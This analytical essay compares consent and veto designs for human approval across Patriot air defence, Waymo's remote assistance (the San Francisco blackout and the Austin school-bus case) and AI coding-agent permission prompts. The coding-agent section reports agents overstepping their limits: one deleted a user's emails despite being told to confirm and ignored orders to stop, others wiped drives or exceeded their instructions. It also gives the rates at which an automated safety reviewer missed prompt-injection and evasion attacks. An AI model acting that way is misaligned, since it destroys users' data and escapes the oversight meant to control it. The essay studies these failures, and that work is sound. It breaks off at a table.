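Researchers call a hold "management by consent" and a veto window "management by exception". Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared the two in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity in the Supervisory Control of Multiple Simulated Unmanned Air Vehicles*. Twelve participants searched for targets with one, two or four simulated drones. They worked under full manual control, with a computer that acted only if they approved its proposals, and with a computer that acted unless they vetoed them. The computer's advice was always right for some participants and right 95% of the time for the others. Management by consent had clear performance advantages over both alternatives. But with only 12 participants, the experiment gives little evidence of how often a trained crew would catch a rare error.

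Requiring human approval is also less reliable under time pressure. In *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (2001), Olson and Sarter had 30 airline pilots fly eight simulated descents, each with a conflict planted in the air traffic controller's instructions or in how the automation carried them out. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially when time was short, so they let the automation proceed. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

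The number of decisions matters too. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007), 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent new targets. Performance and situational awareness fell significantly at 16 missiles, and the results suggested that performance drops once an operator is busy about 70% of the time. The study did not compare approval with veto, but its results suggest that operator workload limits both. A system that waits for approval needs the operator's attention for every action, so it will probably reach that limit sooner as the number of decisions grows.

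Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, favor systems that wait for the operator's consent, except when there is almost no time to respond, because giving consent keeps the operator engaged and so reduces automation bias. That seems right, but an engaged operator can still approve the wrong action, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did.

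### How much of the decision is the operator's

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a way to measure how much a human contributes to an outcome. They call this causal responsibility and distinguish it from assigned duties and legal liability. An operator can have full authority to overrule a machine and still have almost no effect on what happens.

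The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain has none. For an operator who receives a recommendation and then acts, the simplest version of the measure is

R = H(action | recommendation) / H(action)

The denominator is the uncertainty about what the operator will do before the machine's recommendation is known. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If R is 0, the recommendation fully determines the operator's action, and the operator adds nothing. If R is 1, knowing the recommendation doesn't help predict what the operator will do.

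Suppose a machine labels half of all tracks hostile and half friendly, and the operator follows it 99% of the time in both cases. Before the recommendation, firing and not firing are equally likely, so the entropy is one bit. Once the recommendation is known, the entropy falls to 0.08 bits, so the operator's share is 8%. If the operator follows the machine 99.9% of the time, the share is about 1%.

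A careful operator can have a low share, so a low share does not prove laziness. Suppose the machine is right 99% of the time, while the operator, using other evidence, is right 80% of the time and makes errors independently of the machine. Suppose also that hostile and friendly tracks are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. When the operator and the machine disagree, the odds are about 25 to 1 that the machine is right. The operator should therefore follow the machine every time, which makes R exactly zero.

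If shooting down a friendly aircraft is 100 times as bad as missing a hostile one, the operator should instead refuse to fire whenever the other evidence points to a friend. R then rises to about 38%, but the operator lets through about a fifth of the hostile tracks that the machine had correctly identified. An operator with no evidence apart from the machine's output could not follow this rule, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no other evidence.

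R measures an operator's influence, not skill, so an operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 1. Douer and Meyer also acknowledge that their model leaves out time and assumes that the system's behaviour is stable and well understood. Those simplifications don't fit a crew in its first week of a war. Still, the model supports their main conclusion that a policy of keeping a human in the loop is weak evidence of how much the human affects the outcome.

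### The American rule and the case for speed

The main US policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. ARI still described it as current policy in 2026. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive has rules on testing, interfaces and operator control, but does not require a person to approve each attack and sets no minimum time for a decision. ARI objects that an operator who barely glances at a recommendation could satisfy the directive. Hawley similarly complains that an older requirement for "positive human control" of air defences could in practice mean little more than having somebody at the console.

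One reason to leave the rule flexible is that some defences have to act too quickly for human approval. A rocket-propelled grenade travelling at 300 metres a second covers 100 metres in a third of a second. Active protection systems, which vehicles carry to destroy such weapons in flight, respond in milliseconds. Requiring approval for each shot would effectively switch the system off and endanger the people inside the vehicle. These systems also fire at a projectile already on its way, so the decision is easier to make in advance than a decision to attack a person.

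Larger missiles give more warning, but they may arrive together. A crew that spent five seconds on each of 20 incoming missiles in turn would need 100 seconds. Hawley, among the sharpest critics of how the Army used Patriot, accepts that a high level of automation is clearly necessary against such attacks. Hawley also warns of operators who trust a machine too little and stop it from acting when it needs to. Faster missiles leave even less time to decide, since a missile at five times the speed of sound covers about eight kilometres in five seconds.

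American officials have made the same argument about military decisions more widely. DiNapoli quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the command that defends North America, who told the Senate in 2020 that some systems should move from having a human in the loop to having one on the loop. DiNapoli also quotes Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who in 2024 no longer thought a person could be involved each time a machine makes a decision on its own.

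The 2003 figures give some support to firing by default when the crew does not answer in time. Patriot engaged nine real ballistic missiles and one false one. If those proportions held in future, firing would be the better default unless destroying a friendly aircraft was more than nine times as bad as letting a missile through. Commanders who feared chemical warheads, as they did in 2003, could reasonably decide that it was not. But the only supposed anti-radiation missile that Patriot fired at was the Tornado. One case is too few to estimate a rate, but it is a reason to set the default separately for each kind of threat.

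A faulty automatic weapon may also make more than one mistake. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that the damage depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the system runs before someone corrects it. A system that waits for approval stops after each action, while an autonomous weapon could keep firing at the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and a Patriot battery with eight launchers can carry 128 of its newer missiles.

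### Would five seconds help?

ARI's five-second minimum is a compromise. Commanders could waive it when they needed to, and it would not apply to active protection systems or other defences against incoming munitions. Services could also require longer waits where civilians were nearby or targets were hard to identify.

The figure comes mainly from studies of drivers who take back control from an automated car. According to ARI, drivers with less than about three seconds cannot build even a minimal understanding of the situation. More time improves their understanding, but the benefit shrinks after about seven seconds. ARI also cites research in which soldiers got worse at telling friend from foe when position updates were delayed by about ten seconds, and it treats that delay as an upper limit.

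This evidence suggests that a very short veto window is unreliable, but it only weakly supports five seconds in particular, because a driver who looks up sees the road, while a Patriot operator may see only a symbol that the computer has already labelled. Support for the upper limit is weaker still, because working from old position data is different from waiting while fresh data arrives. In the Tornado case, the extra data would probably have corrected the classification, so waiting would have helped the crew.

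ARI accepts that the five-second delay would be a disadvantage if China or Russia used weapons that fired at once. But it says American forces already work with communication delays, and that even fast systems such as the Navy's Aegis leave supervisors a few seconds to intervene. The waiver would reduce the disadvantage further, but a commander who expected a fast war might waive the minimum delay for the whole war.

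The exemption for incoming munitions is a bigger problem. Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and reported a ballistic missile before shooting down the F/A-18, so the exemption would probably have covered both launches. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide, so it would have met the five-second minimum anyway.

An exemption would be safer if it depended on something other than the computer's label. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, which are agreed routes for aircraft coming home. A crew could then treat a track inside a corridor as probably friendly even if the aircraft's IFF equipment had failed. However, an enemy who learned the routes could also use them.

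## Robotaxis that wait for a remote answer: San Francisco and Austin

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. When the driving software can't resolve something with confidence, it can send a question to a person in an office, who may be in another state or in the Philippines. Unlike a Patriot crew, who watch in case a decision comes up, this person responds only when the software sends a question, so the staff's workload depends on how many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco produced more questions than the staff could answer, and some cars stopped in the road to wait. About three weeks later in Austin, Texas, a car promptly received a wrong answer.

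### Advice, and when a car waits for it

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a building site where the cones are in an odd pattern and the software can't tell which lane they close. The car sends a question, and an agent opens live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The agent can rewind the video before answering. The agent usually answers with information, such as which lane is closed. In harder cases, the agent can tell the car to use a particular lane or draw a path for it to consider.

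In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven autonomous vehicle companies about their remote staff. Waymo replied that its agents answer a car's request in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time needed to look at the scene. The agent then takes the next request, which can come from any car. The software steers and brakes throughout, can reject a path the agent suggests, and usually resolves the situation before an agent answers.

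Waymo calls its remote service advice. Someone who only has to say which lane is closed can work with a slightly older picture of the road than a remote driver, who needs a nearly instant one. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the median one-way delay as about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. One Waymo tool comes close to remote driving. It lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a robotaxi at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

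A remote agent who only gives advice can still decide whether a car moves. Waymo's software treats a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns, but it sometimes also asks an agent to confirm that the car may go. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) said that the cars then wait until an agent has dealt with the request. The system is therefore a hold-for-approval design for that action, although an unusual one, because the software selects which of its actions need approval.

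### The San Francisco blackout

The power cut began with a fire at a substation and affected nearly a third of the city. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the area at some point. They had little trouble for the first few hours, and over the day they crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above the usual level and answers slowed. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

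Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. A hearing summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) described these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but there were only 829 cars, some of which stopped more than once. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In at least 63 cases, people had to retrieve the car by hand. Waymo pointed out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total overstates how many long stops were caused by slow remote answers. The total also leaves out waits shorter than two minutes.

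*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effect on emergency services. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. encountered a disabled Waymo. City staff called Waymo's emergency line at 5:28 to have the car moved and called again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked one of the fire units sent to a burning building at 5:32, and the dispatcher who called about it was still on hold at 5:53. One public transport vehicle was delayed 41 minutes behind a stopped car.

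Dispatchers called the emergency line 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo most needed to hear from these callers because they knew which cars were blocking an ambulance or a fire engine. Eventually the mayor contacted the company directly. Waymo's Sam Cooper told the city's supervisors in March, "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard," according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The company had some warning, because dispatchers had called the same line five times during an emergency in June 2025, for 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response.

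Slow answers do not explain every blockage. Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before the surge in requests, and had to move a Waymo out of the way. SFMTA also accepts that the effect of the cars is hard to separate from that of the power cut, which itself jammed the streets.

### How a backlog builds

Waymo has not said how many requests came in that evening or how many agents were on duty, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 40 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 80 a minute. On an ordinary evening, 60 requests come in a minute, and hardly any car has to wait. If the rate rises to 100 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 7.5 minutes.

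After 55 minutes, about as long as Waymo took to suspend its service, the wait is nearly 14 minutes. Even if requests then immediately fall back to 60 a minute, the agents need another 55 minutes to catch up. Such a delay may partly explain why the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension.

On the ordinary evening these agents can handle a third more requests than they receive. That margin would be ample if the cars needed help for unrelated reasons, such as cones or a badly parked van. A minute with 100 requests would then occur by chance less than once a year, and the agents would catch up a minute later. In a blackout the requests are correlated, because all the cars run the same software and those in the affected area reach dark signals during the same few hours. Hundreds of cars can then send the same request, much as two Patriot batteries with the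 same software could repeat each other's mistake.

On a quiet evening, a needless request causes almost no delay. During the surge, it occupies one agent for 30 seconds, which delays every request behind it by three-quarters of a second. About 3,000 requests arrive in the half hour, so one needless request at the start adds about 37 minutes to the other cars' total waiting time. The formula for the value of a hold treats the cost of waiting, W, as a fixed average. Here W rises with each request, and almost all of the increase falls on cars other than the one that sent it.

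The example ignores that real cars often settle the question themselves and leave the queue, which makes it too pessimistic, but it also leaves out the delays caused when stopped cars get in each other's way. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some of the robotaxis in the pictures were blocking other robotaxis. Smith also speculated that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests could make delays keep growing well beyond what a staff shortage would cause.

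If five requests in every hundred came from cars in the way of an emergency vehicle, answering those first would take about 6% of the agents' time, and those cars would hardly wait. The hard part is identifying those requests. SFCTA reports that Waymo has since begun to sort operational problems by urgency and has increased training for the staff who answer its emergency line.

### Waiting in a live lane

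A car parked at the kerb is in a safe state because it can wait 14 minutes for an answer without harming anyone. Stopping in a traffic lane is unsafe, since the car may be holding up an ambulance, and the harm grows the longer it waits.

A self-driving car that can't continue should reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Smith has argued for four years that the standard definition should set a minimum, so that a company cannot count every stop as one. The definition comes from a standard published by the engineering body SAE International, which also ranks cars by their degree of automation. Waymo says its system is at level 4, which means the car must deal with its own failures and stop safely without help. A level 3 car can rely on a person to take over on request. Smith wrote before the blackout that he did not know what Waymo's cars do while they wait for an agent. They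 belong at level 4 if they keep moving safely or reach a minimal risk condition, but level 3 is arguably the right label if they simply pause in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not.

Waymo told Markey in a letter that a car that loses contact with remote staff can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. In the blackout, however, the connection seems to have worked but the remote staff were busy, and some cars stayed at the junction. A fallback that starts only when the connection drops does not cover this case.

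Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, has a broader rule. If its remote staff do not respond "for whatever reason", the truck must carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This is easier for Aurora because a freeway usually has a shoulder, while a jammed junction in San Francisco may have no free space. A city robotaxi would need to stop waiting for an answer sooner, while it can still reach a kerb. With a limit of one minute, cars in the invented example would start pulling over four minutes into the surge. Once parked, they would not block fire engines, though some would have pulled over needlessly, which passengers would dislike.

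Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that the cars' problems during the blackout were an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He said they did not look like a software failure. He asked, "What if this had been an earthquake?" He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble.

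Waymo's timeline partly supports him, since 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension. Cooper explained, according to The Voice of San Francisco, that the company did not cancel trips in progress because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations safely. Suspending a service also doesn't clear the streets at once, because the cars still have to cross dark junctions on their way to a depot. To help much, a suspension would have to come before the first cars got stuck, perhaps when a certain number of signals had gone dark. Waymo had detected some dark signals as early as noon.

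Koopman's distinction between management and software is less clear than it looks, though, because the software's rule about when to ask determined how many agents the company needed. Managers had let the fleet grow without adjusting that rule to match. Waymo says it adopted the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment and is now adjusting them to its current scale.

Zoox, another robotaxi company, said it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more of them or reduces the number of robotaxis available to passengers.

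### Waymo's reply: fewer questions

Waymo's main response was to make the cars decide more often for themselves. It can now tell the cars in a region that a blackout is why the signals are dark, and an alert warns its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. In a regional outage, Waymo has in effect removed the wait for a remote answer at dark signals. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the supervisors that the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" in that situation (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

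This could prevent a backlog, since cutting requests by a quarter, from 100 a minute to 75, would keep them within what the 40 agents can handle. Ten more agents would also be enough, but they would have to be at their desks before the surge began. The software's safety record is another reason to trust it. Waymo's letter reports that, over their first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. If agents nearly always confirmed that a car could cross, the check added little except delay.

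Only Waymo knows whether they did. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff step in. Without that number and a count of how often the agents correctly said no, outsiders cannot estimate what share of errors the check caught. The regional marking also adds a risk, because one mistaken entry would affect every car in the area, whereas a mistaken answer affects only one.

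It also deals with only one cause of correlated questions, and an earthquake or a flood would raise different ones. SFMTA therefore asked the regulator to make companies write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, consult local agencies about them and test them in exercises. Waymo told the regulator that it saw no safety or reliability issue from the blackout that the current rulemaking should address. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported that at a conference earlier in January the company had declined to give the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the 1,593 figure three weeks later.

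In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars, although not all the cars are on the road at once. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reports that the fleet had grown to about 4,000 by October and that Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. To keep February's ratio, Waymo would then need about 470 agents on duty. The company expects to need proportionally fewer, because requests per mile have been falling as the software improves. That is probably true on an ordinary day, but staffing for ordinary days would leave fewer agents per car in a bad hour, when a larger fleet would also send more requests.

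Missy Cummings argued that the blackout showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). She co-wrote the missile experiment in which performance dropped once operators were busy about 70% of the time. If the same threshold applied to Waymo's agents, their answers would get worse as well as slower during a surge. The agents in the invented example are already busy 75% of the time on an ordinary evening.

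### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms (hinged stop signs) extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions on that road to wait. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, describes what happened next in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

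An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car went by, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no collision. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, who broke the law by doing so.

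If the remote agent in the Austin case had never answered, the Waymo would presumably have stayed where it was until the bus retracted its stop arms and left. Waiting there was safe and legally required, and the delay would have mattered little because the car was empty. In San Francisco, however, a car that waited in the road was a hazard. What a car should do when nobody answers therefore depends on why it has stopped, and a single rule for all questions would have been wrong in one of the two cities.

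Waymo's usual safeguard is that the software can reject bad advice, but it did not help in this incident. It may work well when an agent suggests a path that runs into a cyclist, because the car's sensors can detect the cyclist. Here the agent was supplying the fact that the software was unsure of, so the software may have had too little evidence to contradict the answer. Markey's office concluded that the incident "casts doubt" on the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

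The office also asked whether the agent lacked a US driving licence, as Waymo's staff in the Philippines may, or saw outdated video. The first seems unlikely because the agent was in Michigan. The second does too, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove off, and video delayed by a fraction of a second should have shown them. Automation bias is not an obvious cause either, since the software's prompt was an open question with no recommended answer. Waymo judges its agents on correctness and handling time, which could encourage haste, but the NTSB had not determined a cause when it published its account in March.

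Letting the cars decide more for themselves would not necessarily solve this problem. A month before the incident, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle safety regulator, describes how cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026).

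A stricter design would keep the car stopped while its cameras might be seeing an extended stop arm, and would not let one agent release it alone. A second agent could check the same video first. This would double the agents' work on these requests, and a bus that broke down with its arm out would hold up the car for longer. But the extra checks would be unlikely to cause another backlog like the one in San Francisco, because a power cut does not make school buses all stop at once.

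## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to write and run software for a developer. It sends its questions to the developer who gave it the task, who has often turned to other work by then, whereas Waymo's cars send theirs to staff whose job is to answer them. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), one request such as "refactor the authentication module" can trigger dozens of prompts for approval. Because each person gets so many prompts, researchers can measure approval fatigue directly, and several groups tried to in 2026.

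### What the agent asks and what the developer sees

The developer starts the agent in a project folder and describes a task. The language model specifies an action, such as editing a file or running a command. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a session may include hundreds of file operations and commands, all with the developer's access rights.

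The harness can hold an action until the developer consents. Telling the model to ask first is not a hold, because nothing enforces the instruction. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to, though halting a model that is already running is a separate problem.

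Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent systems in April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent was running. Zhong and colleagues compared the default settings of six coding agents. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot asked before their built-in tools changed a file in the project, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor did not. For files outside the project folder, some agents asked, some refused and Cursor allowed the change. Agents also run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system and can do almost anything the developer can. Most of the six compared the text of each command with a list of patterns to decide whether to ask.

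The developer usually sees the command itself, with options to allow it, to allow it and stop being asked about similar ones, or to refuse. The command can be hard to read. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and the prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and then searched the file for the result. A short, routine-looking command such as "python3 setup.py" can reveal even less, because it runs whatever the file setup.py contains.

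### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of how people answer these prompts. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, whatever the tester clicked.

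Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated reviewer built on a language model, and it blocked 937, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had blocked.

These figures also suggest how much a person would add as a second check. Testers who saw only the 116 commands that the reviewer let through would have stopped about 5% of them. They stopped about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked. The reviewer's misses seem to have been harder for people to catch too, although this rests on only six cases.

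The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. Part of the decline may reflect who was still being tested, since people who click quickly may also get through more prompts. But a drop this large is consistent with approval fatigue.

The earlier worked example assumes that one action in a hundred is harmful and that each harmful action costs 10,000. In that case, holding actions for an approver who catches 13.6% of the harmful ones is worthwhile only if waiting costs less than about 12 per action. If the approver catches 5%, the limit is about 3. If only one action in 10,000 is harmful, which may be closer to ordinary coding, wrong refusals cost more than even the 13.6% approver saves. The hold is then not worthwhile, even if waiting costs nothing, unless a harmful action costs much more than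 10,000.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A perfect approver would approve 99% of requests if one in a hundred were harmful, so the high approval rate alone does not prove that people are careless. Users' settings are more informative. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission for some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

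When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, however, users reject 39% of them.

### A machine as the approver

In auto mode, actions still wait for approval, but the reviewer is a machine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes which actions need review. The agent can read and search files without review. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because the developer can inspect and reverse those edits later. Nearly everything else waits for the reviewer, including most shell commands and requests to websites.

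The reviewer reads the developer's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not see the agent's explanations, so these cannot mislead it. Nor does it see the files and web pages the agent has read, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker (prompt injection). A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reasons about the flagged actions. In Anthropic's tests, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second pass reduced this to 0.4% but also let through some dangerous actions that the first had caught.

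The reviewer has to judge whether the developer authorised an action as well as whether it is dangerous. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a force-push, which overwrites the shared copy of a project's history. The developer authorises one by asking for it by name, but not by asking Claude to "clean up the repo". An explicit request therefore lifts most blocks, but within auto mode it cannot lift the built-in block on sending code or secrets to outsiders. Users can also list actions that always need a person's approval, such as publishing code to a shared repository.

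After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the agent is running where it cannot ask anyone, the run ends instead. If wrong blocks hit 0.4% of harmless actions at random, it would take about 5,000 such actions to reach 20. But wrong blocks probably cluster, for example when a task keeps needing a company server that nobody has configured the reviewer to trust. The return to manual approval also leaves a difficult decision to a developer who may not have looked at the agent for hours.

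Anthropic first released this system as an optional research preview, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, except for users who had already chosen another setting. In October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

### How far the comparison holds

Anthropic was studying its own product and benefits if customers stop reviewing by hand. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The research vendor recorded the testers' answers, which gives some protection against bias, but no outside group has repeated the comparison.

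The testers also had little to lose. A tester who approved a destructive command may have been careless, or may have guessed correctly that nothing could break. Developers protecting their own work would probably block more than 13.6%. But the setting does not explain the decline within sessions, because it did not change between the first prompt and the fiftieth.

The planted commands were clearly dangerous, and clear danger is what an automated reviewer should find easiest. Anthropic's own harder tests gave worse results:

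| Test of the automated reviewer | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Planted commands from the study with testers | 11% |
| 52 real actions in which an agent exceeded its instructions | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, a safety company, to defeat the reviewer | 7%, down from 12% before changes |

The 17% miss rate matters most because those actions came from real sessions at Anthropic. But it is based on only nine misses out of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The figure also comes from an earlier version of the reviewer. Anthropic found some of the 52 actions because an employee had refused them, so people would appear better at catching such actions on this set than they really are.

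In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the developer had agreed to it. A developer who reads the prompt is much less likely to make that mistake, because they know what they meant. This supports Wang and colleagues' main argument that human participation is indispensable because a request like "fix this bug" leaves out things that no model can recover. They also noted in April that no system they had examined trusted a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Anthropic's new default comes close to doing so, although users can still require prompts for particular actions.

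Comparing catch rates also means little without the rate of wrong blocks, since a reviewer that refused everything would catch 100%. The 0.4% rate of wrong blocks, from 10,000 actions by Anthropic's own staff, suggests that the reviewer did not simply refuse everything, but staff at an AI company may use the tool differently from other customers.

Anthropic offers two further pieces of evidence, both weaker than they look. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or type of work. In the other test, Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attacks on three Claude models in auto mode,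 and none succeeded. But even without the reviewer, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average, so the reviewer had almost nothing left to stop.

The evidence is good enough to say that this reviewer catches more than a person clicking through dozens of prompts, but it does not show that the reviewer beats a careful person who rarely has to answer one. Anthropic accepts this, calling auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks every action carefully. It advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

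### What developers do on their own machines

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have. Harm definitely occurred in 158 of them. One agent wiped an entire drive and another destroyed irreplaceable personal documents. Some reports of harm or demonstrated attacks made clear whether the user could recover the data, and 40% of the losses in those reports were at least partly permanent.

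Problems with human review were a cause in 105 of the 290 reports, often together with model errors or gaps in the harness. In 80, the user had switched off prompts to avoid answering hundreds of them per session, so the agent acted without asking. In 31, the prompt did not contain enough information for a sound decision. Studies that measure how people answer prompts, such as Anthropic's, do not cover users who switched them off.

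Public reports cannot show how often agents cause harm, and they leave out the cases where a developer read the prompt and refused. They do show that approval prompts can fail because users find the waiting too burdensome.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and a third said they skimmed them. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained, "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Evidence from Anthropic's testers suggests that people who say they read carefully may overestimate their care, although someone can read a request carefully and still not recognise a dangerous command.

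About three-quarters of the practitioners said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so for unexpected requests. Nearly all were more willing to grant read-only access. If developers really behave this way, a dangerous command should get more attention than an average prompt, but in Anthropic's test it got very little, even early in the session.

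Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found little sign that those who review code strictly are also stricter about actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The distinction between code and actions matters because an action can do damage that never appears in the finished code, such as deleting data.

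Knowing the risks did not seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% said they approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many incidents they hear of and how many actions they approve. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unreviewed approvals than others for six of the seven types of action. The survey relies on volunteers' self-reports, so it cannot show why. Its results are consistent with the trial in Pakistan, where physicians trained in the weaknesses of AI still followed its errors.

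### Rules written in advance

If people answer prompts badly when they are busy, they could decide beforehand instead. Yan tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions, such as handling email and a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

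One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten, including every one that overreached, to the participant. The last group first wrote four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Who decided | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Time per person |
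|---|---|---|---|---|
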